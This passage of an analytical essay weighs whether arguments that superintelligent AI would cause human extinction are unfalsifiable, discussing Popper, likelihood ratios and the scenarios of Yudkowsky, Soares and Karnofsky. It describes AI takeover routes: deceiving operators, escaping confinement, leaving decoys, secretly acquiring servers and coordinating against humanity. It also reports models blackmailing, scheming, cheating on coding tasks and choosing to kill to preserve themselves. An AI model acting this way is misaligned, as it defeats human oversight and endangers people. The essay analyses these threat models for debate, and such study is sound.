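# Existing means of catastrophe as a reply to the charge that AI extinction arguments are unfalsifiable

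## The extinction argument, the charge against it and the reply from existing means

Some AI researchers and writers argue that if companies build AI far more capable than people, it will probably kill everyone. A common objection, the unfalsifiability charge, is that nobody could ever test this claim. Critics say that proponents either do not explain how an AI would kill everyone or rely on technology that does not exist, so no observation could count against them. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of the AI company Mechanize have each made a version of this charge. Some proponents answer with the existing-means reply, which is that an AI would not need new technology because people already have, or could build with known science, the means to cause a catastrophe. They usually list engineered pandemics, manipulation of people, sabotage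 of infrastructure and economic control.

Writers on the subject shift between three different outcomes. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. *Catastrophe* is harm short of either, on the scale of many millions of deaths or the collapse of societies. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), counts humanity as defeated if AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so a person could accept his argument and still doubt that humanity would go extinct.

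### Motive, ability and outcome

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has worked on the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a fairly standard statement of the extinction argument. It concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI divides the danger into a claim about motive and a claim about ability, with extinction as the result. That extinction would result needs its own support, so it is clearer to count it as a third claim.

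The motive claim is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such an AI would seek resources and control because both help achieve almost any goal. People would get in the way because they live off air, water, sunlight and food that the AI could put to other uses, and because they could build a second AI to compete with it.

To support the ability claim, MIRI asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than normal people. In a week, they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific progress, which is a stronger claim, since faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. MIRI concedes that tests would be a bottleneck but replies that fast thinkers would find ways to need fewer of them. On this view, a superintelligence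 would beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

The outcome claim is that everyone dies, rather than living on under AI control. MIRI again argues from resources, saying that an AI indifferent to people would use up what they need or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of building things. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively.

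Some of these claims can be true while others are false. An AI might want control but have no way to take it, or it might take control and leave some people alive in places it had no use for.

Proponents do not all hold the view in this tidy form. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument as premises and a conclusion, the reply in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* was that people reach it by a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, and not by a crisp deduction. Fair enough, but a reader still has to know which part of the view a given piece of evidence supports. A list of weapons is evidence about ability and outcome. It gives an AI no reason to use them. The charge and the reply therefore mainly concern ability and outcome, and motive can stay in the background. (Misuse, where people use AI as a tool for their own ends, is a separate case,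 because the people bring the motive with them.)

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Proponents long left the means of extinction unspecified, on the grounds that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrates this in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay in his Sequences. He cannot guess what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make against a lesser grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. He calls this a "testable, falsifiable prediction", since a draw or a loss would refute it. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, he cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that the car will end up at the airport.

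MIRI applies the same thought to superintelligence, by analogy with the chess program Stockfish, and accepts that predicting the specifics "seems impossible today". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly distinguish hard calls from easy calls. They point out that nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but anybody can predict that a given ticket will lose. Quirk quotes this passage with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*

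An argument is not defective merely because it leaves out the means. But each example gives a separate reason for confidence in the outcome. In the airport case, Yudkowsky requires the friend to have both motive and ability. The friend must want him to catch the flight, plan well enough to get there and know the city. Kasparov has a long public record of beating people, and the lottery odds can be calculated. A superintelligence has no record, so our confidence that it would win can be no greater than our confidence in the separate argument for its strength.

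The chess analogy also leaves the outcome unclear. The rules of chess define losing, but a forecast that AI would beat humanity doesn't specify whether people would die or only lose control. The means matter here because some ways of winning would leave survivors.

### The nanotechnology illustration

When people pressed for an example anyway, the usual one was molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines with atomically precise parts, some of which could copy themselves. In the best-known version, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI with internet access gets unwitting people to help make the first crude machines. Those machines build better ones, which multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

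Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence's real plan would work at least as well as one that a human can think up. He chose nanotechnology because others, above all Eric Drexler in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, had already analysed in some detail what physics would allow.

The illustration also addresses the AI's dependence on people, who operate the power stations and chip factories it needs. An AI that killed those people would soon stop running unless it had something to replace them, such as self-copying machines that can build other machines. Yudkowsky makes independence from human infrastructure part of what the AI achieves, and anyone who replaces nanotechnology with a more ordinary means has to explain how the AI would gain that independence another way.

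Nobody has built such machines, and experts disagree about whether anybody could. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports no scientific consensus on whether the technology is feasible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not regard them as a reliable guide to what such manufacturing could do. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell describes its review as shallow, and the people it interviewed generally thought some form of the technology plausible in principle. The technology's feasibility is therefore disputed, which is a weaker criticism than calling it impossible.

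Some sympathisers thought the nanotechnology example harmed the cause. *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong by someone who designed novel arrangements of atoms for a living, complains that talk of nanotechnology "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". The post also argues that an AI arriving *and* nanotechnology working cannot be more likely than an AI arriving, so the added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. The writer thought the detail unnecessary too, since a smarter-than-human AI could take control by "less magical means" such as manipulating people and rigging elections. This is an early form of the existing-means reply, but the post argues only that an AI could take control, not that everyone would die.

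The next year MIRI looked for routes, meaning described paths from an AI's actions to a stated outcome. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) asked LessWrong readers how an AI might get from an internet connection to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. MIRI wanted routes for preparation, and also because concrete pictures of doom probably motivate people better than abstract arguments. Some readers objected. One called it a request for "scary stories" and said that real analysis would start with a couple of pages specifying the available technology, the AI's requirements and its motives. Another comment parodied such stories with an AI in 1920 that does arithmetic over the phone, ends up with all the big companies' financial calculations and takes over the world. The parody's point was that these stories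 credit AI with things that the underlying technology would make possible without it.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had moved nanotechnology out of the main line of the argument. They write in their online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that it "isn't critical to the argument", and the takeover scenario in their book deliberately leaves out a general ability to manufacture things atom by atom. They have not given up the idea, however, and predict in the same supplement that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they also grant that the technologies at the end of their story are "all speculative, in a sense". They consider the exact inventions hard to predict, but think it is easier to predict how close those inventions would come to the limits of physics.

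### What "falsifiable" means

The critics' term "unfalsifiable" comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science who wanted a way to tell scientific theories from other kinds. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so a single black swan would refute it, though no number of white swans could prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the general form, in which "all As are X" is equivalent to "no A is not-X" and is therefore refuted by a single A that is not X.

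By contrast, the claim that there is a black swan *somewhere* is an existence claim. One black swan would prove it, but no number of lakes without one would refute it, because there could always be another lake to search. "There is some means by which AI could kill everyone" has the same form, which largely explains why arguments about means are so frustrating. A critic who rules out nanotechnology has ruled out only one possible means.

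Popper was more forgiving than people who invoke him tend to assume. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful, and that some could become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred system did. He also did not require scientists to drop a theory at the first bad result. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper approved of this rescue because it made a new prediction that could have failed. He objected to rescues that predict nothing new, and accused Marxists of making them when the first communist revolutions happened in countries other than those their theory had predicted. By the same test, a proponent of the extinction argument who replaces a discredited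 route to extinction with another should make a new prediction that could fail.

### How far the means exist

The means of catastrophe described as "existing" can be graded by how speculative they are. Humans have *already used* some of them. Others are *buildable*, meaning that known science would allow them but nobody has made one. Others, such as molecular nanotechnology, are *disputed* because experts disagree about whether anyone could ever build them.

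Fraudsters, armies and monopolists, among others, already use manipulation, sabotage and economic control. Engineered pandemics are only buildable. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, laboratories modify viruses in ordinary research, and several states have run biological weapons programmes. But nobody is known to have started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, so listing engineered pandemics among the means that humans "already have" overstates the case. The grade also depends on how many people the pandemic would have to kill. A pathogen that would kill *everyone* is more speculative than one that would kill a great many people, and known science does not settle whether one that lethal could exist.

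Even where humans have used a means, they have used it on a smaller scale, sabotaging particular facilities or cornering particular markets but never doing either worldwide. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* mentioned Stuxnet, malware that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and pointed out that breaking the machines is far from taking useful control of them. Another suggested that an AI could gain resources legitimately by running a very successful business, and someone replied that it would have to deal with anti-monopoly law.

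The grades also change over time. Early critics of the nanotechnology story doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. That step of his illustration is no longer in dispute, though the self-copying machines still are.

### What the reply has to do

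The reply meets the complaint that proponents only ever name impossible technology, because it names possible technology. It may not help much against the complaint that nothing could count against the conclusion, since a proponent can give up any of the means it lists and keep the conclusion.

The other question is whether the reply weakens the claim that extinction is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim, that extinction is nearly certain if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say that their book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude", and compare it to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison, but they still call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

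Relying on more ordinary means makes it easier to believe that an AI could use them but harder to believe that nobody would survive, which weakens the case for near-certain extinction. Nanotechnology as Yudkowsky describes it, if it is possible at all, would leave no survivors and no need for human workers. Pandemics and blackouts are plainly possible, but people have lived through both, and an AI that relied on them would still need someone to keep the power on. Defenders of near-certainty reply with the lower-bound argument that if known means would suffice, a more capable AI with better means would also succeed. But this argument requires that known means be enough to cause extinction, not just a catastrophe.

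## Which unfalsifiability charge is being made

Critics who call the extinction argument unfalsifiable mean different things. Ng complains that nobody has told him how extinction would happen. Andreessen wants a hypothesis that could fail and some sign that danger is near. The founders of Mechanize want predictions about the AI systems people already use. A group of researchers who take no side on the danger worry that nobody could safely run the decisive test. A list of existing means of catastrophe can be a good answer to one of these objections but irrelevant to another.

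### No mechanism, and a negative to prove

Ng made his version of the charge in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in the 2023 Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He had sought out people worried about extinction to ask how it could happen. Some said that a bad actor might use AI to create a bioweapon. Others said that an AI might wipe people out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", and that showing it couldn't was akin to proving a negative. He wrote that he could no more do that than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

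So Ng had already heard the existing-means reply, or at least the first item on its list, and it did not persuade him. He had a point, because the word "bioweapon" names a means but omits nearly everything a reader needs to judge the claim, such as what the AI would add, why the disease would reach everyone and why nobody would stop it. It is also an example of misuse, so it gives no reason to think that an AI would do such a thing by itself. The comparison with other species supplies a motive of sorts (indifference) but no means.

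Ng doesn't say what would satisfy him, but proponents can answer the complaint about vagueness by describing a route to extinction in enough detail that a critic can point to the step that would fail. Naming a means of catastrophe provides only part of that description.

His complaint about proving a negative is harder to meet, because it concerns who has to prove what. Even after hearing a detailed route and finding the hole in it, Ng could be told that it was only an example. His aliens make the right point here, which is that being unable to rule something out is no reason to expect it. (As a comparison of the two risks they are less good, since companies are trying to build superintelligence and nobody is trying to build the aliens.)

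### "Some means" and "this means"

The trouble comes from the existence claim. Suppose S(m) stands for "an AI that used means m would kill everyone". A proponent might assert either of two things:

- There is some m for which S(m) is true.
- S(m) is true of this particular m, say an engineered pandemic.

A critic can refute the statement about *some* means only by showing that S(m) is false for every m, including means nobody has thought of, but can refute the statement about the pandemic by showing that some people would survive it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have tried this kind of analysis on a few named means.

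The existing-means reply therefore gives critics several claims they could refute in place of one they couldn't, provided that the proponent really asserts them. Someone who says "a pandemic would be enough" has made such a claim. If they say only "a pandemic, for instance", they risk very little, because they can drop the example and keep their argument.

A general law can sometimes prove a negative of this kind. Physicists do not examine each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. A critic could look for a similarly general reason why no means would ever reach every human being. But nobody has found a law of nature that protects a species from extinction, and the fossil record suggests that there isn't one. The critic therefore has to examine routes to extinction one at a time, which is what Ng complained about.

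Whether a claim can be falsified also depends on its verb. "AI *could* kill everyone" is an existence claim, and no number of years of survival would refute it. The same is true of "AI *will* kill everyone" without a date, but "AI will kill everyone by 2040" is false if anybody is alive in 2041. Survival could count against "A superintelligence *probably would* kill everyone" without refuting it. If somebody built one and people survived, a forecaster who had put the chance of death at 95% might say we had been lucky. We would be right to trust that forecaster less, and would probably disregard the forecaster after a second or third survival.

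Read literally, Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a universal claim like "all swans are white", not an existence claim. A single superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, though the two sides would need to agree how long to wait, or a proponent could always say that the AI had not killed everyone yet. The best-known version of the extinction argument is therefore falsifiable by Popper's definition, but critics reasonably object that the refutation would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build a superintelligence.

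A list of existing means of catastrophe mainly supports the claim that AI could cause extinction. To show that it probably would, a proponent also needs evidence about what the AI would want and how well people would defend themselves.

### No hypothesis and no danger zone

In June 2023, a few months before Ng's letter, Andreessen (2023) called the extinction argument non-scientific in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it and how we would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". He said these questions mostly go unanswered, apart from the reply "You can't prove it won't happen!"

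That last complaint is the same as Ng's, but Andreessen's request about the danger zone is different. He wants to know what we would see on the way to a catastrophe, whereas Ng wants to know how the catastrophe itself would happen. A measurable warning sign would presumably satisfy Andreessen, together with a statement of what proponents would conclude if it never appeared.

Relying on existing means makes it much easier to name a warning sign. An AI would have to be good at biology to cause a pandemic, and good at breaking into computer systems to sabotage infrastructure. People can measure these abilities, and developers and outside evaluators already test for some of them. It is much harder to say which ability to measure if the worry is self-copying nanomachines that nobody knows how to build. So a proponent who relies on existing means can tell Andreessen that an AI that fails a given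 test is not yet dangerous by that route.

This doesn't test the extinction claim. An AI might fail every biology test and still be dangerous in some other way. An AI that passed them all might be able to cause a catastrophe but not to kill everyone, and it might have no inclination to do either.

Andreessen rejects the motive claim. He writes that AI "doesn't want" anything because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Listing weapons doesn't answer that objection. A proponent could argue from misuse instead, but Andreessen treats people doing bad things with AI as a separate risk, under its own heading. A terrorist's bioweapon would be an example of that risk, not of an AI deciding to kill us.

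A premise-by-premise version of his argument is available because Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show. They had several language models extract each guest's premises, including unstated ones, and then look for the points where opposing guests parted ways. They worked from Andreessen's interview and not from his essay, but the complaint is the same. In their reconstruction it goes roughly as follows:

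1. Arguments for extinction by AI have no testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability.
2. Claims without these are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world yet limited enough for a code bug or blind rule-following to derail it.
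5. So the arguments are unfounded speculation.

Unfalsifiability is only part of this case. A proponent who produced a perfect test would still have to answer the alleged contradiction, and citing existing means of catastrophe doesn't help with that. It helps a little with the third step, since a pandemic is less extraordinary than a swarm of nanomachines. But the extraordinary part of the claim is that everyone dies, and that is just as extraordinary when the weapon is familiar.

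Truong and colleagues pair this argument with an opposing one from Yudkowsky's interview on the same show. Yudkowsky's critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get past security measures. It then moves to an unmonitored computing cluster and improves itself until it is smart enough to kill everyone. The models classified the root disagreement between the two men as being about whether such arguments are testable and coherent. This is unusual, because about two thirds of the root disagreements across nearly 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk concerned what causes what or what will happen.

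The models' description of Yudkowsky's scenario as testable seems too generous to him. People can test whether an AI can deceive its operators or find security holes. But there is no test for the step from "improves itself" to "kills everyone", and this version doesn't say how the AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky also expects the AI to conceal its escape and leave a decoy behind. If he is right, we could not conclude from a quiet period that we were outside the danger zone, and Andreessen's question would remain open.

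### No predictions about the AI we have

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize the book's theory of AI motives. They take the book's central thesis to be that present training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

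They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has some support from the systems we can observe. They say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, which they agree would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares do in fact appeal to earlier AIs. Their online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour that they think their theory predicts:

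- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

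Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think a theory of *human* drives fits the list better than a theory of alien ones, and they add that the behaviour is rare. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, yet we rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, which they say the theory of alien drives "would most naturally predict".

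Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence of one. But the comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies, and we already know a great deal about what coworkers are generally like.

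Two criticisms in the Mechanize essay are in some tension. If the behaviour of current AIs points away from the theory, then evidence can count against it, and it isn't unfalsifiable. The criticisms fit together better as a complaint about the theory's proponents. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or predict that AIs this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along. Popper accused the Marxists of doing the same. If this history is accurate, the criticism is serious whether or not "unfalsifiable" is the right word.

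To satisfy these critics, a proponent would have to predict something about the next few AI systems that a believer in friendly or human-like AI would not. Naming existing means of catastrophe does not supply such a prediction. If a pandemic replaced the inventions in the book's scenario, the theory would still imply the same things about how a chatbot will behave next year.

Vasco Grilo reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and readers there defended the book without mentioning weapons. One commenter objected to any demand for empirical evidence, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had complained years earlier about people who accept only one form of evidence. Another argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not show up until systems are very capable. This commenter said that if a person can think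 of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a future AI will think of it too.

The argument is reason to worry, but it only shows that an AI *could* deceive its trainers. It is also no better supported than its premises, and the important one, that training produces goals nobody intended, is about how real systems turn out. The commenter has more or less conceded that the theory can't be tested early and argued that we should take it seriously anyway, which is a respectable position but doesn't rebut the charge of unfalsifiability.

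A different commenter called the dispute over *alien* preferences a red herring. The commenter argued that people also have preferences that others don't share, so a single human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too, probably for selfish reasons. That reply answers the point about Hitler, since blackmail and cheating are just as worrying when they resemble human behavior. It also abandons part of the book's thesis, that an AI's preferences would be strange as well as dangerous.

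### The test nobody can safely run

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, worry that we may have no way to find out whether the danger is real. They take no position on whether it is. Unless we are already confident that AI would not kill everyone, we should not test whether it would by building it and watching. Less direct experiments usually require powerful AI too, so they add to any risk.

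The obvious alternative is a theoretical model. They explain what a useful model needs with an example in which Alice has built a rocket and Bob doubts that it will reach the Moon. Bob argues that the rocket is aimed at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. A model can be wrong about many things and still help settle this argument, but it must at least include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time.

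They then do the same for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would result in human extinction. A model that could help to evaluate the argument for this has to meet several conditions:

- Human concerns can't be basic parts of the model. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of specifying what people value.
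- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around the restrictions that people place on it, such as acting through others, copying itself, disabling the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.

The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous answer, experts must work out the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best, which they can do for simple games but not for the real world. Each condition makes the model more complicated, and nobody can solve complicated models. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real. They allow that a model too complicated to solve could still be useful for experiments.

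Answering this concern requires a safe substitute for the full test, and existing means of catastrophe provide part of one. Epidemiologists can model how a disease spreads without releasing it, and security researchers can attack an isolated copy of a computer system. Weapons designers exploded single nuclear bombs in deserts and learned a lot about what would happen if many fell on cities.

A superintelligence is supposed to be dangerous because it would combine means of catastrophe, respond to our defences and try things we hadn't thought of. Tests of individual means leave this out, so they are better evidence about whether a particular means could cause a catastrophe than about whether an AI could use it to kill everyone.

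### Likelihood ratios instead of falsification

Some proponents reply that all these critics misapply falsifiability. Few claims about the future can be refuted by a single observation, and evidence usually makes them somewhat more or less likely. An aeroplane can fail in many ways, and fixing one defect leaves the others, but nobody calls aviation safety unfalsifiable. This reply is partly fair, although aviation engineers can use records of real crashes to learn which defects matter.

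The usual alternative to falsification is Bayesian. Instead of asking whether an observation would refute a claim, it asks how much likelier the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio, and it tells us how far to change our minds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

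The Mechanize essay is a good test case for this. Take the claim that present training methods give AIs goals that would be deadly in a superintelligence. The observation is that nobody has caught an AI in ordinary use plotting to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the claim starts at even odds of being true, and that we would have a 99% chance of seeing no plots if it were false.

Barnett and colleagues think the claim naturally predicts plots, so they might give only a 10% chance of seeing no plots if it were true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. The odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:10, and the probability of the claim falls from 50% to about 9%.

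Yudkowsky and Soares think a weak AI will act friendly whatever its goals are, because its makers trained it to. They might give a 90% chance of seeing no plots even if the claim were true. If that chance is 99% when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, and seeing no plots lowers the claim's probability only from 50% to about 48%.

The two sides can therefore agree on the observation, the starting odds and the arithmetic, and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the chance that an AI with deadly goals would have given itself away by now. This is a dispute about a probability rather than the definition of science, and researchers can gather evidence on it, for example by testing how well current models hide what they are doing.

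Under this method, proponents must also accept that if seeing a plot would make their claim more likely, seeing no plot makes it less likely, even if only slightly. Similarly, they can cite the six kinds of behaviour in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix as evidence for the theory only if they also accept that a generation of AIs that never blackmailed, cheated or flattered anyone would count against it.

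How much AI progress supports a proponent's view also depends on the rival view. People who long predicted very capable AI have predicted better than those who said it wouldn't arrive. But someone who expected equally capable AI, and expects us to survive it, predicted the same progress. The likelihood ratio of that progress between expecting extinction and expecting survival is therefore about 1, so it barely favors either view.

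None of this prevents cheating, because the percentages come from judgement, and a person who picks them after seeing the result can make any theory look good. Committing to them beforehand helps. In the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or "what they supposedly imply". A bet on extinction would not work, because someone who bet on it and won could not collect, so the two sides would have to find an earlier event on which they disagree.

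The existing-means reply may make this charge harder for proponents to answer. Needing undiscovered technology to kill everyone would explain why today's AIs haven't tried. But if existing means are enough, less capable AIs could try, and we should expect to catch a failed attempt sooner. A proponent can answer that a sensible AI would wait until it no longer needed people to run its power stations, but in that case existing means are not enough by themselves.

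## What the published scenarios specify and what they assume

Some proponents have answered complaints like Ng's by publishing scenarios, which are routes told as stories. A vivid story tends to feel likelier than a dull one, so it helps to take a scenario apart before judging it. Most have five parts:

- the *means* that do the damage, such as a pathogen
- the *agent* that uses them, with its abilities and motives
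- the *steps* the agent takes before it can use them
- the *outcome*, which may be extinction, disempowerment or catastrophe
- the *dates*, if the writer gives any

A part of a scenario is *known* if people have already done it or measured it, and *assumed* if the writer supplies it without such evidence. Writers may reasonably assume one part in order to study another, but a scenario is not evidence for the parts its writer assumed. In the nanotechnology story, Yudkowsky assumed both the means (self-copying machines) and the agent (a superintelligence). Later writers use more familiar weapons, which raises the question of whether they had to assume more about other parts of their scenarios.

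### Several hundred million copies

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tries to describe an AI catastrophe without assuming superintelligence. He supposes an AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. One such AI would not be a great threat, but he argues that there could be several hundred million of them almost immediately.

The number comes from the gap between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapts both costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. His footnotes put training at 10^30 FLOP and running one copy at 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives:

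10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could run 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky points out that 300 million copies would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, which might bring their numbers into the billions.

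The calculation is right, but it assumes the developer has as much computing power after training as during it. A company that owned its computers could run the copies on them once training finished, but a company that rented them would have to pay again. When a reader asked about this, Karnofsky replied that if investors had funded a speculative project, at least as much additional money would probably be available once it had worked.

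*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post that works through Karnofsky's essay, originally put the cost of training at much more than the world's wealth, but a reader found an arithmetic error. At the 2021 price of $1 for 10^17 FLOP, 10^30 FLOP would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the $100 trillion that the post gave for world wealth. The $100 trillion was also wrong. It is roughly the world's annual output, and the corrected post puts wealth at $510 trillion. The arithmetic error doesn't affect Karnofsky's own figures. The post also estimates that the price of computing halves every 2.5 to 4 years, which would bring the cost to between $150 billion and $750 billion by 2036, the year in which Karnofsky sets his example.

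Karnofsky's assumptions about computing look odd in 2026, mainly because he assumed a training run as large as 10^30 FLOP. That is 50,000 times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP at which *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no single training run had yet used more computing than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, though the group was extremely unsure. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, it will probably have taken far less than 10^30 FLOP to train.

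If training took less computation, the danger would come sooner but there would be fewer copies. Suppose training takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for a fictional model of late 2025, and the running cost stays the same. Dividing the training computation by the running cost then gives about 1.3 million copies for a year, which is fewer than the number of people in the US armed forces, rather than a hundred times more. This is probably too low, because a large AI company has more computing power than one training run uses, and the copies might think faster than people. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of the leading AI work at about 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to 15 million people. But Karnofsky can no longer rely on the number of copies alone. He also needs them to be good at making money and acquiring computers, and to do it before anyone stops them.

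### Motive and coordination by stipulation

In this essay, Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He is open that this is an assumption, and he leaves the reason for later essays. There is nothing wrong with this, because if hostile AIs could not win, nobody would need to worry about whether they would be hostile.

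The premise includes coordination as well as motive, however, and the argument depends heavily on coordination. An obvious objection is that different companies and governments will have their own AIs, which will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is true if all the AIs are on one side, but the objection was that they might not be.

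When readers pressed him on this, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs built by very similar processes had at least a reasonably high chance of sharing goals, or of finding it easier to deal with each other than with us. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* lends him some support, since near-identical AIs should be good at predicting one another. But the post also notes that humans have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and are still bad at making promises others can rely on. It adds that a manager with a million new staff would have no idea what to do with them. Unlike the doubts about coordination, this seems to be more a problem for the AIs' employers than for the AIs, who could supply their own managers.

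The copies' great weakness is that people can switch off their servers. Karnofsky therefore has them acquire an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit people to buy it for them, using money, threats or promises of good treatment later. They might also stay on their employer's servers and pretend to do ordinary work. Once they had a headquarters, the copies would build up weapons and human allies until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People might even build the headquarters themselves. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* suggests that a government racing a rival would put its best AI in a hardened site with its own power supply, for reasons unrelated to helping the AI.

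Karnofsky says little about how AI would finally defeat humanity. He mentions overwhelming military force, control of other people's computer systems and very powerful weapons such as bioweapons, and thinks some combination of these would be enough. He counts it as a defeat if everyone is enslaved or contained, so he doesn't need any of these to kill everyone. He makes a good argument that an enormous, hostile and united workforce of experts would be extremely dangerous. I doubt many critics would dispute this, but they would deny that such a workforce will exist.

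### Who keeps the power on

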